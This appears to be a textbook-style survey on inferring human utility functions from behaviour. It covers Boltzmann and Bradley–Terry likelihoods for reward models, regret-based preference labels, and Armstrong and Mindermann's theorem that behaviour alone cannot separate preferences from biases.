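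$$r(\xi_D) \ge r(\xi) \quad \text{for every possible path } \xi$$

Any candidate that fails this test gets a likelihood of zero. "Utility" here means whatever the demonstration maximises. One wobble of the hand can permanently rule out the right candidate, as one mistaken ruling by the chess judge did, while a function that scores every path equally always passes. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, proposed choosing a reward function under which the demonstration scores clearly higher than the alternatives. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that others turned to probabilistic rules because real demonstrations are noisy and people care about things that the designer's list of features leaves out.

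Boltzmann rationality allows for this noise. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person picks option $c$ from a set $C$ as

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

For a demonstration, $C$ contains every path the person could have shown. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and $1/\beta$ is called the temperature. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random and the robot learns nothing. As $\beta$ grows, the rule approaches exact optimality.

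The frank guest from the tea example fits this formula. With two options worth 1 and 0, a guest with $\beta \approx 2.2$ asks for their favourite drink 90% of the time. If the designer had assumed $\beta = 1$, the predicted rate would be 73%, and a robot that started with equal probabilities would assign only 73% to the requested drink being the favourite after one request.

Only the product of $\beta$ and the reward appears in the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. For two options, the formula rearranges to

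$$r(A) - r(B) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

A difference in utility is therefore the logarithm of the odds that the person picks one option over the other, in units of $1/\beta$. Suppose two people like tea equally, but one is careless when ordering. If the designer assigns both the same $\beta$, the robot will infer that the careless one likes tea less.

### Pairwise labels

When labellers pick the better of two chatbot answers, the standard likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians proposed in 1952. It is Boltzmann rationality with two options and $\beta$ set to 1:

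$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The reward model is a neural network that computes $r$ for a given prompt and answer. Developers train it by minimising the average of $-\ln P$ over the labels, which makes the choices people made as probable as possible. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller picks A. Adding 100 to both scores would not change this prediction, so a score has meaning only relative to another score.

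With one labeller, the gap between two scores measures how consistently that person prefers one answer. But developers pool labels from many people, and a 73% majority produces the same gap whether each labeller picks that answer 73% of the time or 73% of labellers always pick it. In the book chapter *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert similarly complains that a reward model compresses many dimensions of preference into one number. He adds that labellers' preferences can shift during a long batch, although the model treats their labels as independent.

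The frequency of labellers' mistakes also carries information that an agent needs when it faces risk. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, labellers who make no mistakes will prefer the prize to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so the agent cannot learn from their labels whether to gamble.

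Under Bradley–Terry, the labels do differ, because labellers sometimes make mistakes. They would choose the safe outcome over the prize about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize has utility 11, and about once in 8,100 if it has utility 9. The agent's attitude to the gamble would then depend on these very rare mistakes, and on the assumption that people make them at exactly the rate in the formula.

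### Statements, corrections and the off switch

A reward function scores what a robot does, so it can't score a person's words or a push on the robot. To handle such feedback, Jeon and colleagues ask the designer to also specify the set of options the person was choosing from and a *grounding*, which maps each option to robot behaviour. The Boltzmann formula then applies to that behaviour. They call any feedback that fits this scheme a reward-rational choice.

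| Feedback | Assumed options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on offer | That path |
| Push on the arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Off switch | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the designer lists | A random path among those that fit the words |
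| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | The robot's path, or the path the person expected |

The last row differs from the likelihood in Everitt and Hutter's value learner, where a reward of 1 meant that the state was worth 1. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished the robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. On that reading, a reward of +1 means only that the robot did at least as well as the person expected.

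The option set determines what a robot can learn from an instruction. Jeon and colleagues use the example "Do not go into the water". Standing still obeys this, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would probably have said so. To put numbers on this, suppose the only possible instructions are "do not go into the water", which allows both standing still and walking around the pond, and "stand still". One owner values standing still at 1 and walking around at 0, and the other has the reverse values. "Do not go into the water" averages 0.5 for both owners, but "stand still" is worth 1 to the first and 0 to the second. With $\beta = 2$, the first owner says "do not go into the water" 27% of the time and the second 73%. A robot that started at fifty-fifty would become 73% confident that it should walk around after hearing that instruction. If the designer had left "stand still" off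 the list, the robot would have learned nothing from it.

The same applies when a person pushes the robot to correct its path. In one of their gridworld illustrations, the robot can learn from a demonstration that reaching the goal is good, because some of the alternatives don't reach it, but it learns nothing about the goal from a correction, because every corrected path ends there. The person usually isn't shown a list of options, so the designer has to guess which options they are choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) illustrates how this guess can be wrong with a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they never noticed the cheap ones.

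In this formalism, "utility" is a score for robot behaviour under which the person's feedback is approximately the best option on the designer's list. The score doesn't include how the person feels about giving that feedback. The polite guest asks for tea to avoid being a nuisance, so the guest is choosing partly between things to say. If the options represent only the drink that arrives, no positive $\beta$ can reproduce this guest's behaviour, because under the Boltzmann model a tea-lover always asks for tea more often than a coffee-lover does.

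A shared formula makes it easy to combine different kinds of feedback. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function, the designer multiplies their likelihoods, possibly with a different $\beta$ for each. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with Boltzmann demonstrations and refines the result with Bradley–Terry comparisons. It also gives each feature its own $\beta$, since someone who is watching a laptop may forget how close a mug is to a person. When the robot asks for a comparison, it tells the user which features to focus on, and its likelihood sets $\beta$ to zero for the others. In a user study, these explanations helped the robot recover the user's reward function more accurately. However, the likelihood still assumes that users ignore all the features they weren't told to focus on.

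### Summed reward or regret

A labeller may also compare two clips of behaviour, each several steps long. The usual rule adds up the rewards within each clip and puts the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula. This assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens in it. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by *regret*, which for a clip $\sigma$ without chance events is

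$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward obtainable from situation $s$ onwards. Regret is the obtainable reward lost through the moves in the clip, so it is zero if every move was optimal. The formula for the label is the same as before, with negative regret in place of summed reward.

One of their examples is a vehicle that gets −1 for every step until it reaches its destination. Say it starts five steps away. One clip shows it driving two steps towards the destination, and the other shows two steps away from it.

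| | Two steps towards | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −2 | −2 |
| Best possible total from the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |
| Chance of being preferred, by summed reward | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 98% | 2% |

Now suppose labellers do prefer the first clip 98% of the time. A learner with the regret rule can explain this with the true reward function, −1 per step. Under the summed-reward rule, that function predicts an even split, so a learner with this rule needs a function that makes the two sums differ by 4, such as 0 for each step towards the destination and −2 for each step away. The regret learner therefore infers that people want the vehicle to arrive soon, while the summed-reward learner infers from the same labels that they dislike watching it drive the wrong way.

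This second function is the *optimal advantage function*, which scores each action by how much worse it is than the best available action. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the summed-reward rule generally learns an approximation of this function when the labels come from regret. It also proves that maximising the exact advantage function as if it were a reward leads to the same best policies as maximising the true reward, which may be why the summed-reward rule works as well as it does.

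The proof assumes the world stays the same. Suppose someone opens a shortcut that begins with two steps back. An agent that gets −1 per step will take it if it saves time, but an agent that still counts each step back as −2 has no reason to. In practice, the learned function also contains errors, and Knox and colleagues found that these often bias an agent towards or against ending the task. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the summed-reward likelihood of equal-length clips, but if it turns −1 per step into +1, the vehicle gets the most reward by never arriving.

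In the 2022 study, Knox and colleagues tested which rule describes people better. They taught people a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with money standing in for reward, and asked them to compare clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss (the quantity that training minimises) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's actual choices probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret predicted the labels better than summed reward, but it left much of people's behaviour unexplained. Both rules led to near-optimal driving when there were enough labels, but regret did so more often when there were fewer.

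The regret rule also makes a demanding assumption, that labellers can recognise an optimal move when they see one. It also changes how to interpret the scores from a chatbot's reward model. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT trained on labels for single answers and then optimised each answer as if nothing followed it. If labellers judge answers by summed reward, as the standard theory assumes, this procedure ignores the rest of the conversation for no stated reason. Knox and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that the procedure makes sense if the labels reflect regret, since the score then already includes each answer's effect on the conversation's prospects. For example, a good clarifying question may be worth little in itself but still be the best possible move, so the two interpretations would score it differently.

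### What labellers believe about the agent

Regret compares a clip with perfect behaviour and assumes that perfect behaviour will follow, but a labeller may expect something worse. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Suppose a labeller values the time saved at 10 and a fall at −1,000. If they trust the car, they prefer the cliff road. If they think it has a 2% chance of going over the edge, the expected loss from a fall is 20, which outweighs the time saved, so they prefer the detour. A learner that uses the regret rule would treat the preference for the detour as evidence that the labeller doesn't mind the delay.

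Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the optimal advantage in the formula with the advantage under the policy that the labeller *believes* the agent will follow. To test whether such beliefs matter, they recruited 259 people to compare videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers balanced the groups at 46 each. They analysed only the answers given with extremely high confidence.

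The three groups differed (p = 0.033), and people who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person is picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The study is reasonable evidence that beliefs about the agent affect labels, but with this much filtering it is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary labelling.

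They also simulated labellers who were right or wrong about how often an agent moves at random. When the agent never did, labels from someone who knew this led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 if the labeller assumed random moves half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, the accurate belief again led to a higher return, −7.36 against −8.45. But the accurate belief did worse when the agent moved at random 10% of the time. Labels based on the true rate led to a return of 1.47, compared with 3.11 for labels that assumed a perfect agent.

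Under the belief-based rule, the utility function still describes what the person wants, but the labels also depend on what the person thinks of the agent. The designer has to specify or infer that opinion before the labels provide any evidence of what the person wants.

### What the noise stands for

Economists have inferred preferences from choices with a similar formula since the 1970s, using what they call *discrete choice models*. These models let them predict how people would respond to changes that nobody has tried. For instance, Rawat and Rust describe a model of the Danish car market that researchers used to predict the effects of lower taxes on new cars. Their review shows that the economists' models and the usual methods of inverse reinforcement learning share most of their mathematics but explain differently why people's choices look random.

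In the economists' account, people always pick the option with the highest utility, without error. An option's utility is $r + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a part that the person knows but the observer can't see, such as a sudden craving. If these hidden parts are independent draws from the bell-shaped Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities for the observer follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, with the spread $\sigma$ of the hidden part in place of $1/\beta$. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning treats the same randomness as error in carrying out a plan. A third tradition, maximum entropy, gives the person a bonus for being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would want that, although they cite work by other economists in which the bonus represents the effort of finding out about the options.

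The choice between these accounts affects what a robot should do. Suppose a guest orders tea on 90% of visits and coffee on the rest. With $\sigma = 1$, the gap between the drinks is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, under all three accounts. Should the robot always bring tea without waiting for an order?

If the coffee orders are mistakes, it should always bring tea. Each mistake leaves the guest 2.2 worse off and happens on a tenth of visits, so always bringing tea gains 0.22 per visit. If the guest orders coffee on days when they really want it, always bringing tea loses about 0.11 per visit. The maximum-entropy account gives the same loss, because its bonus for unpredictability equals the average of the hidden part of utility that the economists assume. The estimated utilities are identical in all three cases, but only in the first do they include everything the guest wants.

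With a series of choices, the accounts can also imply different utilities. Say a traveller can turn left onto a single road, or right onto a road that later splits in two, and all three routes have the same observable reward. Under the error rule, the traveller plans correctly but may err at each junction, and so turns left half the time. Under the economists' rule, the traveller turns left only a third of the time, because turning right lets them choose between the branches later, when they will know which suits them better that day. If an observer sees travellers turn right two times out of three, the three routes can be equally good under the economists' rule, but under the error rule with $\beta = 1$, turning right must be better by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

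## Why observed behaviour cannot settle the likelihood

If a designer doesn't know which of these rules people follow, the agent could hold probabilities over rules as well as over utility functions, and update both on what it observes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did something similar when they inferred people's preferences together with particular flaws in their planning, such as short-sightedness, but they had drawn up the list of flaws themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an agent couldn't work out both the rule and the utility function without such a list, however much behaviour it observed.

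### The ambiguity in faultless behaviour

Even someone who makes no mistakes leaves some doubt about what they want. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result. Take a fixed environment and a reward function $r$, and let $\Phi$ be any bounded function that gives each situation a number. Then the reward function

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

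leads to exactly the same behaviour as $r$. Here $s$ is the present situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ the weight of the next step relative to this one. The person's action can't change $\Phi(s)$, and whatever it costs them through $\Phi(s')$ they get back one step later.

For example, one reward function gives the vehicle −1 for every step until it arrives. If $\Phi$ is the number of steps left and $\gamma$ is 1, that function becomes the one that gives 0 for each step towards the destination and −2 for each step away.

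Armstrong and Mindermann consider this ambiguity manageable, because watching a person who acts optimally in enough different environments removes every part of it that affects which behaviour is best. For instance, the shortcut that begins with two steps back can distinguish these two reward functions. Mistakes create a further ambiguity, which can remain even after the agent has seen the person in every environment.

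### Every reward function fits every policy

A *policy* $\pi$ specifies what a person does in each situation. A *planner* $p$ is a behaviour model that takes a reward function $R$ and returns the policy $p(R)$ of someone with that reward function, including any mistakes they make. A pair $(p, R)$ is *compatible* with the person if $p(R) = \pi$.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows the person's whole policy, so that further observation has nothing to teach it. To find the reward function by Bayes' rule, the agent needs the likelihood

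$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

Their planners are deterministic, so $P(\pi \mid R, p)$ is 1 if planner $p$ turns $R$ into $\pi$ and 0 otherwise. The likelihood of $R$ is therefore the total prior weight of the planners that do so. Without a prior $P(p)$ over planners, this sum is undefined. The tea robot used such a sum when it gave equal weight to frank and polite guests.

For any two compatible pairs, Bayes' rule gives

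$$\frac{P(p_1, R_1 \mid \pi)}{P(p_2, R_2 \mid \pi)} = \frac{P(p_1, R_1)}{P(p_2, R_2)}$$

Complete knowledge of the person's behaviour eliminates the incompatible pairs and leaves the odds between all the others exactly where the designer put them.

Many pairs of planner and reward function fit the same observed behaviour. For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour by itself therefore rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add a converse, that a designer who commits to one planner can always find a reward function from which it produces $\pi$, unless that planner can never produce $\pi$.

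### Three readings of a smoker

Suppose a man lights a cigarette after every meal and at no other time, and a robot built to help him has a complete description of this policy. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs that are compatible with any policy, including his.

They use the *indifferent planner* $p_\pi$ from the proof above, a *greedy planner* $p_g$ that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function $R_\pi$ that gives 1 to whatever the policy prescribes and 0 to everything else. They define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so $-p_g$ always picks the action with the lowest reward.

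| Pair | What the man wants | How he chooses | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | To smoke after meals and only then | Picks what he wants most | Keep him supplied |
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Nothing in particular | Follows fixed habits | Anything, since he doesn't mind |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | To avoid whatever he does | Picks what he wants least | Hide the cigarettes after meals |

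On the third reading, the man hates smoking after meals and does it with perfect consistency because he is perfectly anti-rational. (By the same logic, he would love a cigarette between meals.)

His friends would probably say that he enjoys smoking, would rather be healthy, and is addicted. This fourth reading fits the same observed behaviour as the other three. Under the first two readings he never makes a mistake, under the third he makes one at every step, and under this one he is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

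The robot could not settle which reading is right by asking the man, because what he says is also part of his policy. If he says he wants to give up, then on the first reading he likes saying so at that moment, on the second he says it out of habit, and on the third he says it because he would rather not say it.

A robot that has to act under this much uncertainty risks doing badly. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved for corrupted rewards to show that any policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible policy. If the robot brings the man cigarettes half the time, it is wrong half the time whether he loves or hates them, and no other policy has a better guarantee.

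### Simplicity does not single out the right pair

Results of this type, known as "no free lunch" theorems, often matter little in practice because they treat all hypotheses alike, and a learner can usually avoid them by preferring simple ones. The indifferent planner looks contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor to rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length $K$ of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A typical simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit. Take any compatible pair $(p, R)$. A short program can apply $p$ to $R$ and output the policy, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the pair. Another short program can take the policy and output "ignore the reward and do this". In symbols,

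$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the two short programs. This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest, so the indifferent reading is within a few bits of the simplest reading possible. The same argument works for the greedy and anti-greedy ones.

The friends' reading has a second problem. If $(p, R)$ is compatible, then so is $(-p, -R)$, because the two minus signs cancel: $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. For the smoker, the negated pair describes a man who would like to be ill, dislikes cigarettes, and errs in exactly the opposite direction. The descriptions of the two pairs differ in length by a couple of minus signs.

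If a value-learning robot gave equal weight to the utility functions $R$ and $-R$, every outcome would have an expected utility of $\tfrac{1}{2}R - \tfrac{1}{2}R = 0$, and the robot would have no reason to do anything. If it gave one slightly more weight, it would act as if that one were true. Which one gets more weight could depend on whether it is easier to express maximising a reward or minimising a cost in the programming language.

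Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help much. Penalising slow programs would not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward function or a simple planner doesn't help either, because in each degenerate pair one of the two is trivial. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a patchwork that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

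### Which parts of the argument are informal

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the friends' reading and every other pair takes millions of symbols to write. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages. In these, a short program can perform each step of the construction, such as applying a planner or flipping a sign, though what counts as short is a matter of intuition.

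They also conjecture that the "reasonable" pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case a simplicity prior would actively favour the wrong answer. By "reasonable" they mean that the pair agrees with human judgements about rationality. They have no formal definition of the term, since giving one would come close to solving the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a reasonable pair contains a great deal of information beyond the policy, because judgements about what is irrational are very detailed. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this bias is for each product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. What counts as irrational also varies between cultures, between people in the same culture,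 and even within one person, depending on the order of the questions.

This is plausible but not conclusive. People's behaviour is very complex, and the reasonable pair might be the shortest way of generating it. The proofs establish that simplicity can't be relied on to pick out the right pair, but they leave open whether it would favour a wrong one.

Someone who only wants to predict events can use any split that gives the right predictions, but a value learner promotes one half of the split and tries to correct for the other, so it matters where the line falls. This difference answers a possible objection, which is that physics has the same ambiguity and nobody gives up on physics because of it. A physicist could list everything that ever happens as the "initial conditions" of the universe and leave the laws of nature empty.

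### Normative assumptions

Choosing between compatible pairs requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about the reward function or the planner that no observation could establish. Examples are that paying more because of a random number is a mistake, and that paying more for better chocolate is not. The robot also needed a normative assumption about the guest who orders coffee on a tenth of visits, because it had to treat those orders as either slips or cravings before it could decide whether to bring tea unasked.

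They describe their theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without further premises. The comparison needs care because what a man wants is usually considered a fact about him, and "he wants to stop smoking" doesn't mean that he ought to. The "ought" comes in through the planner, because calling an action a mistake means that he should have acted differently by his own standards. This judgment also licenses the robot to act differently on his behalf.

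The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. In what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*, we have unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open.

He traces the difficulty to researchers' normal preference for whichever model predicts better. A perfect model of the smoker predicts when the smoker will next light up, but a robot that relied on accuracy alone could only imitate him. To do better than the smoker, the robot needs a model of mistakes to determine which parts of his behaviour to keep and which to discard. Greater accuracy can't supply that model, because all the compatible pairs predict equally well.

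Christiano doubts that writing down how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals is any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He also warns that a principled answer might be the wrong one, because if we asked what the human brain is optimising, the most likely answer would be something like reproductive success. Cognitive scientists might eventually conclude that the question was badly posed.

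### Where the assumptions could come from

In a narrow domain, a simple assumption may be good enough. Christiano accepts that people driving from one place to another behave roughly rationally, so that a simple model of their errors is about right. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the quality of the recommended routes improved by 16–24%. They had no need to prove that drivers aren't anti-rational lovers of traffic jams. Christiano doubts that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences spread well beyond one simple domain. (How much damage a slightly wrong model does is a separate question.)

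People also seem to solve the problem every day. They often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, and hardly anyone would take the smoker for perfectly anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers as well. If people agree, they must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A machine might then be able to use the same assumptions.

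*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a designer labels a few examples of biases and preferences, and the algorithm forms roughly the right categories. The algorithm can then use these categories to interpret everything people have written about themselves, including psychology papers and novels. Without them, it can only treat those texts as more behaviour to predict, and a statement such as "I want to stop" has no special authority as evidence of what the speaker wants.

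In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. Armstrong argues that the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, is formally very close to a taste and has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. The algorithm would go wrong whenever it moved beyond the labelled cases, and making it more intelligent wouldn't help, because the categories would be poorly defined.

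Language models trained on human writing can now generate the ordinary explanation that the smoker is probably addicted, which makes the optimistic scenario easier to believe. But repeating judgements that people have often written down is easier than extending them to cases that nobody has judged. A designer could also collect data on the behaviour of people whose goals are known, but someone would have to supply those goals.

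### Looking inside the head

A person's brain might contain evidence about what they want that their behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could hold except one unlikely pair of tens, but Bob is playing very confidently. She matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to match the bet.

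If we could read the procedure in her head, we would see whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But to do that, we would need to know which pattern in her brain stands for "my chance of winning".

Armstrong's follow-up post, also called *Learning human preferences*, takes up this last condition with the example of a full diagram of an agent's program whose labels have been erased. Someone restoring the labels could swap "beliefs" and "preferences", or could draw the boxes so that the "action selector" contains almost the entire program and the other two merely pass signals along. The second diagram is a version of the indifferent planner, and simplicity tends to favour it because it has fewer boundaries to specify.

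Armstrong's informal account of the theorem includes an agent whose program is a few lines long. The agent presses button 0 repeatedly until an outsider presses a button marked X, then presses button 1 until the outsider presses X again. Even though we know exactly how the agent works, we can't tell what it prefers. It may like pressing button 0, in which case pressing X amounts to coercive brain surgery. It may like pressing button 1, in which case pressing X frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or pressing X may change which of the two it enjoys.

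For humans, the follow-up post proposes adding assumptions about preferences, such as that they change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. Each assumption rules out some ways of labelling the diagram, and enough of them might leave only sensible labellings. The designer has to add these assumptions explicitly, because observation can reveal the program but not the labels.

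### What an observer can learn from a learner

Two papers from 2026 examine how much an observer can infer under more specific assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) is about people who are still finding out what they like. In the simplest setting, a person repeatedly picks from the same options and sees a reward each time, while a predictor sees only the picks.

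Their weaker assumption is that the person is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that the person's average loss per round, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The predictor can then do nearly as well as the person by guessing in every round that the person's last pick is the only option worth anything. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the predictor's total loss is at most 1 more than the guaranteed limit on the person's total loss.

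The predictor can't learn how the other options compare. Suppose a viewer watches a thriller every night. She counts as a no-regret learner whether she enjoys only thrillers or enjoys every genre equally. Whatever reward function the predictor guesses, its total error grows in proportion to the number of nights under at least one of these possibilities.

Now suppose she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, and her estimates of how much she likes each genre converge on the truth. She will sometimes watch a comedy, and how often she does is evidence of how much she likes comedies. The predictor can take the logarithms of the observed frequencies and divide by $\beta$, much as one recovers a utility difference from the odds of a choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound the resulting error, and its average per round tends to zero if the viewer learns at a typical rate and keeps watching every genre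 reasonably often.

The predictor has to be given $\beta$, and the bound applies only after the person has tried every genre. The predictor learns about the genres she likes less from the times she picks them, and those picks are informative only because the formula fixes how often someone with given tastes would make them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the formula models limited human reasoning poorly, since a person who followed the Boltzmann formula exactly would have to estimate every reward perfectly.

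### Detecting a biased user

The viewer's errors fade as she learns. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers users who never correct their errors, because they misperceive the results of their choices. Each option succeeds or fails, and the user learns from what they think happened. An observer sees the choices and tries to tell whether the user is biased.

A diner might remember every good meal correctly but remember half of the bad ones as good. To this diner, a restaurant that serves a good meal 20% of the time would seem to do so 60% of the time, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and one that serves a good meal 60% of the time would seem to do so 80% of the time. The diner would behave exactly like an unbiased diner in a town where the two restaurants serve good meals 60% and 80% of the time, provided that both diners start with the same beliefs and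 explore in the same way.

Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices, and doesn't know how good the restaurants are, can do no better than chance at telling these two diners apart, however long they watch. In simulations, their classifiers were right 50% of the time. An observer who could also see how the meals turned out learned which diner was which.

The paper's results for *confirmation bias* are more encouraging. The surer a diner with this bias is that a restaurant is good, the more likely they are to overlook a bad meal there, so they can keep returning to a poor restaurant for ever. In one simulation, the biased user had lost 17 times as much as the unbiased one after 1,000 rounds.

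An observer can expose this bias by arranging for the diner's favourite restaurant to serve a run of bad meals. A biased diner will keep coming back when an unbiased one would go elsewhere. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the diner was confident enough in the restaurant beforehand, a long enough run makes the next choice a reliable test. In simulations, after 16 forced failures in a row, a single choice identified whether a user was biased about 95% of the time, assuming biased and unbiased users were equally common.

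The same intervention can fail to detect a fixed bias like the first diner's, because forced failures reveal nothing if the bias consists only in missing some successes. It is also unknown whether someone who only watches could detect confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues consider 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real users and think fabricating outcomes should be prohibited.

This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which already assumes the agent knows how the person would react to any run of bad meals. The test works because the observer considers only two kinds of diner, both of whom want good food. A diner who kept going back out of habit, or because a friend worked there, would also look biased.

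## How errors in the likelihood change the inferred utility

The designer has to assume a likelihood, because behaviour alone doesn't determine which one is right. Any likelihood simple enough to write down will fit real people only approximately. A small error in the likelihood sometimes causes only a small error in the inferred utility function, but in other cases it leads the learner to infer nearly the opposite of what the person wants.

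### Accurate predictions from the wrong utilities

In a 2017 post on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans simulate a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper. The work lowers her utility by 1, and the learner has to infer how much she values finishing the paper. A fully rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, but Alice leaves it until the last day.

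One version of the learner assumes that Alice chooses optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it is very confident that she values finishing the paper at less than 1, meaning that she doesn't care about it. When she finally does the work, its estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because noise is its only explanation for the whole sequence. Another version allows that Alice may give too much weight to immediate costs, and it never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

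Choosing the likelihood that predicts best would not reliably prevent such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work is right on 99% of days. A model that has the goal right but mispredicts two days for some other reason is right on only 98%, so a learner that selects for accuracy would choose the wrong utility function. Steinhardt and Evans accept that a correct account of someone's goal should, in principle, also predict the details of how they work, but they warn that simple models have predicted better than more faithful ones before, for example when predicting the next word of a text.

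### Options the person never had

A likelihood can also misspecify the options the person was choosing between. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shopper overlooks the cheap peanuts and buys a more expensive packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and smaller quantities.

Suppose the robot considers two kinds of shopper. A thrifty shopper values the cheap packet at 1 and the flashy one at 0, and a showy shopper has the reverse values. Under the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, a thrifty shopper would buy the flashy packet 27% of the time and a showy shopper would buy it 73% of the time. Five purchases of the flashy packet move the robot from even odds to 148 to 1 in favour of "showy". If the robot's likelihood had accounted for the shopper seeing only the flashy packet, the odds would have stayed even,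 because both kinds of shopper buy the only packet they can see.

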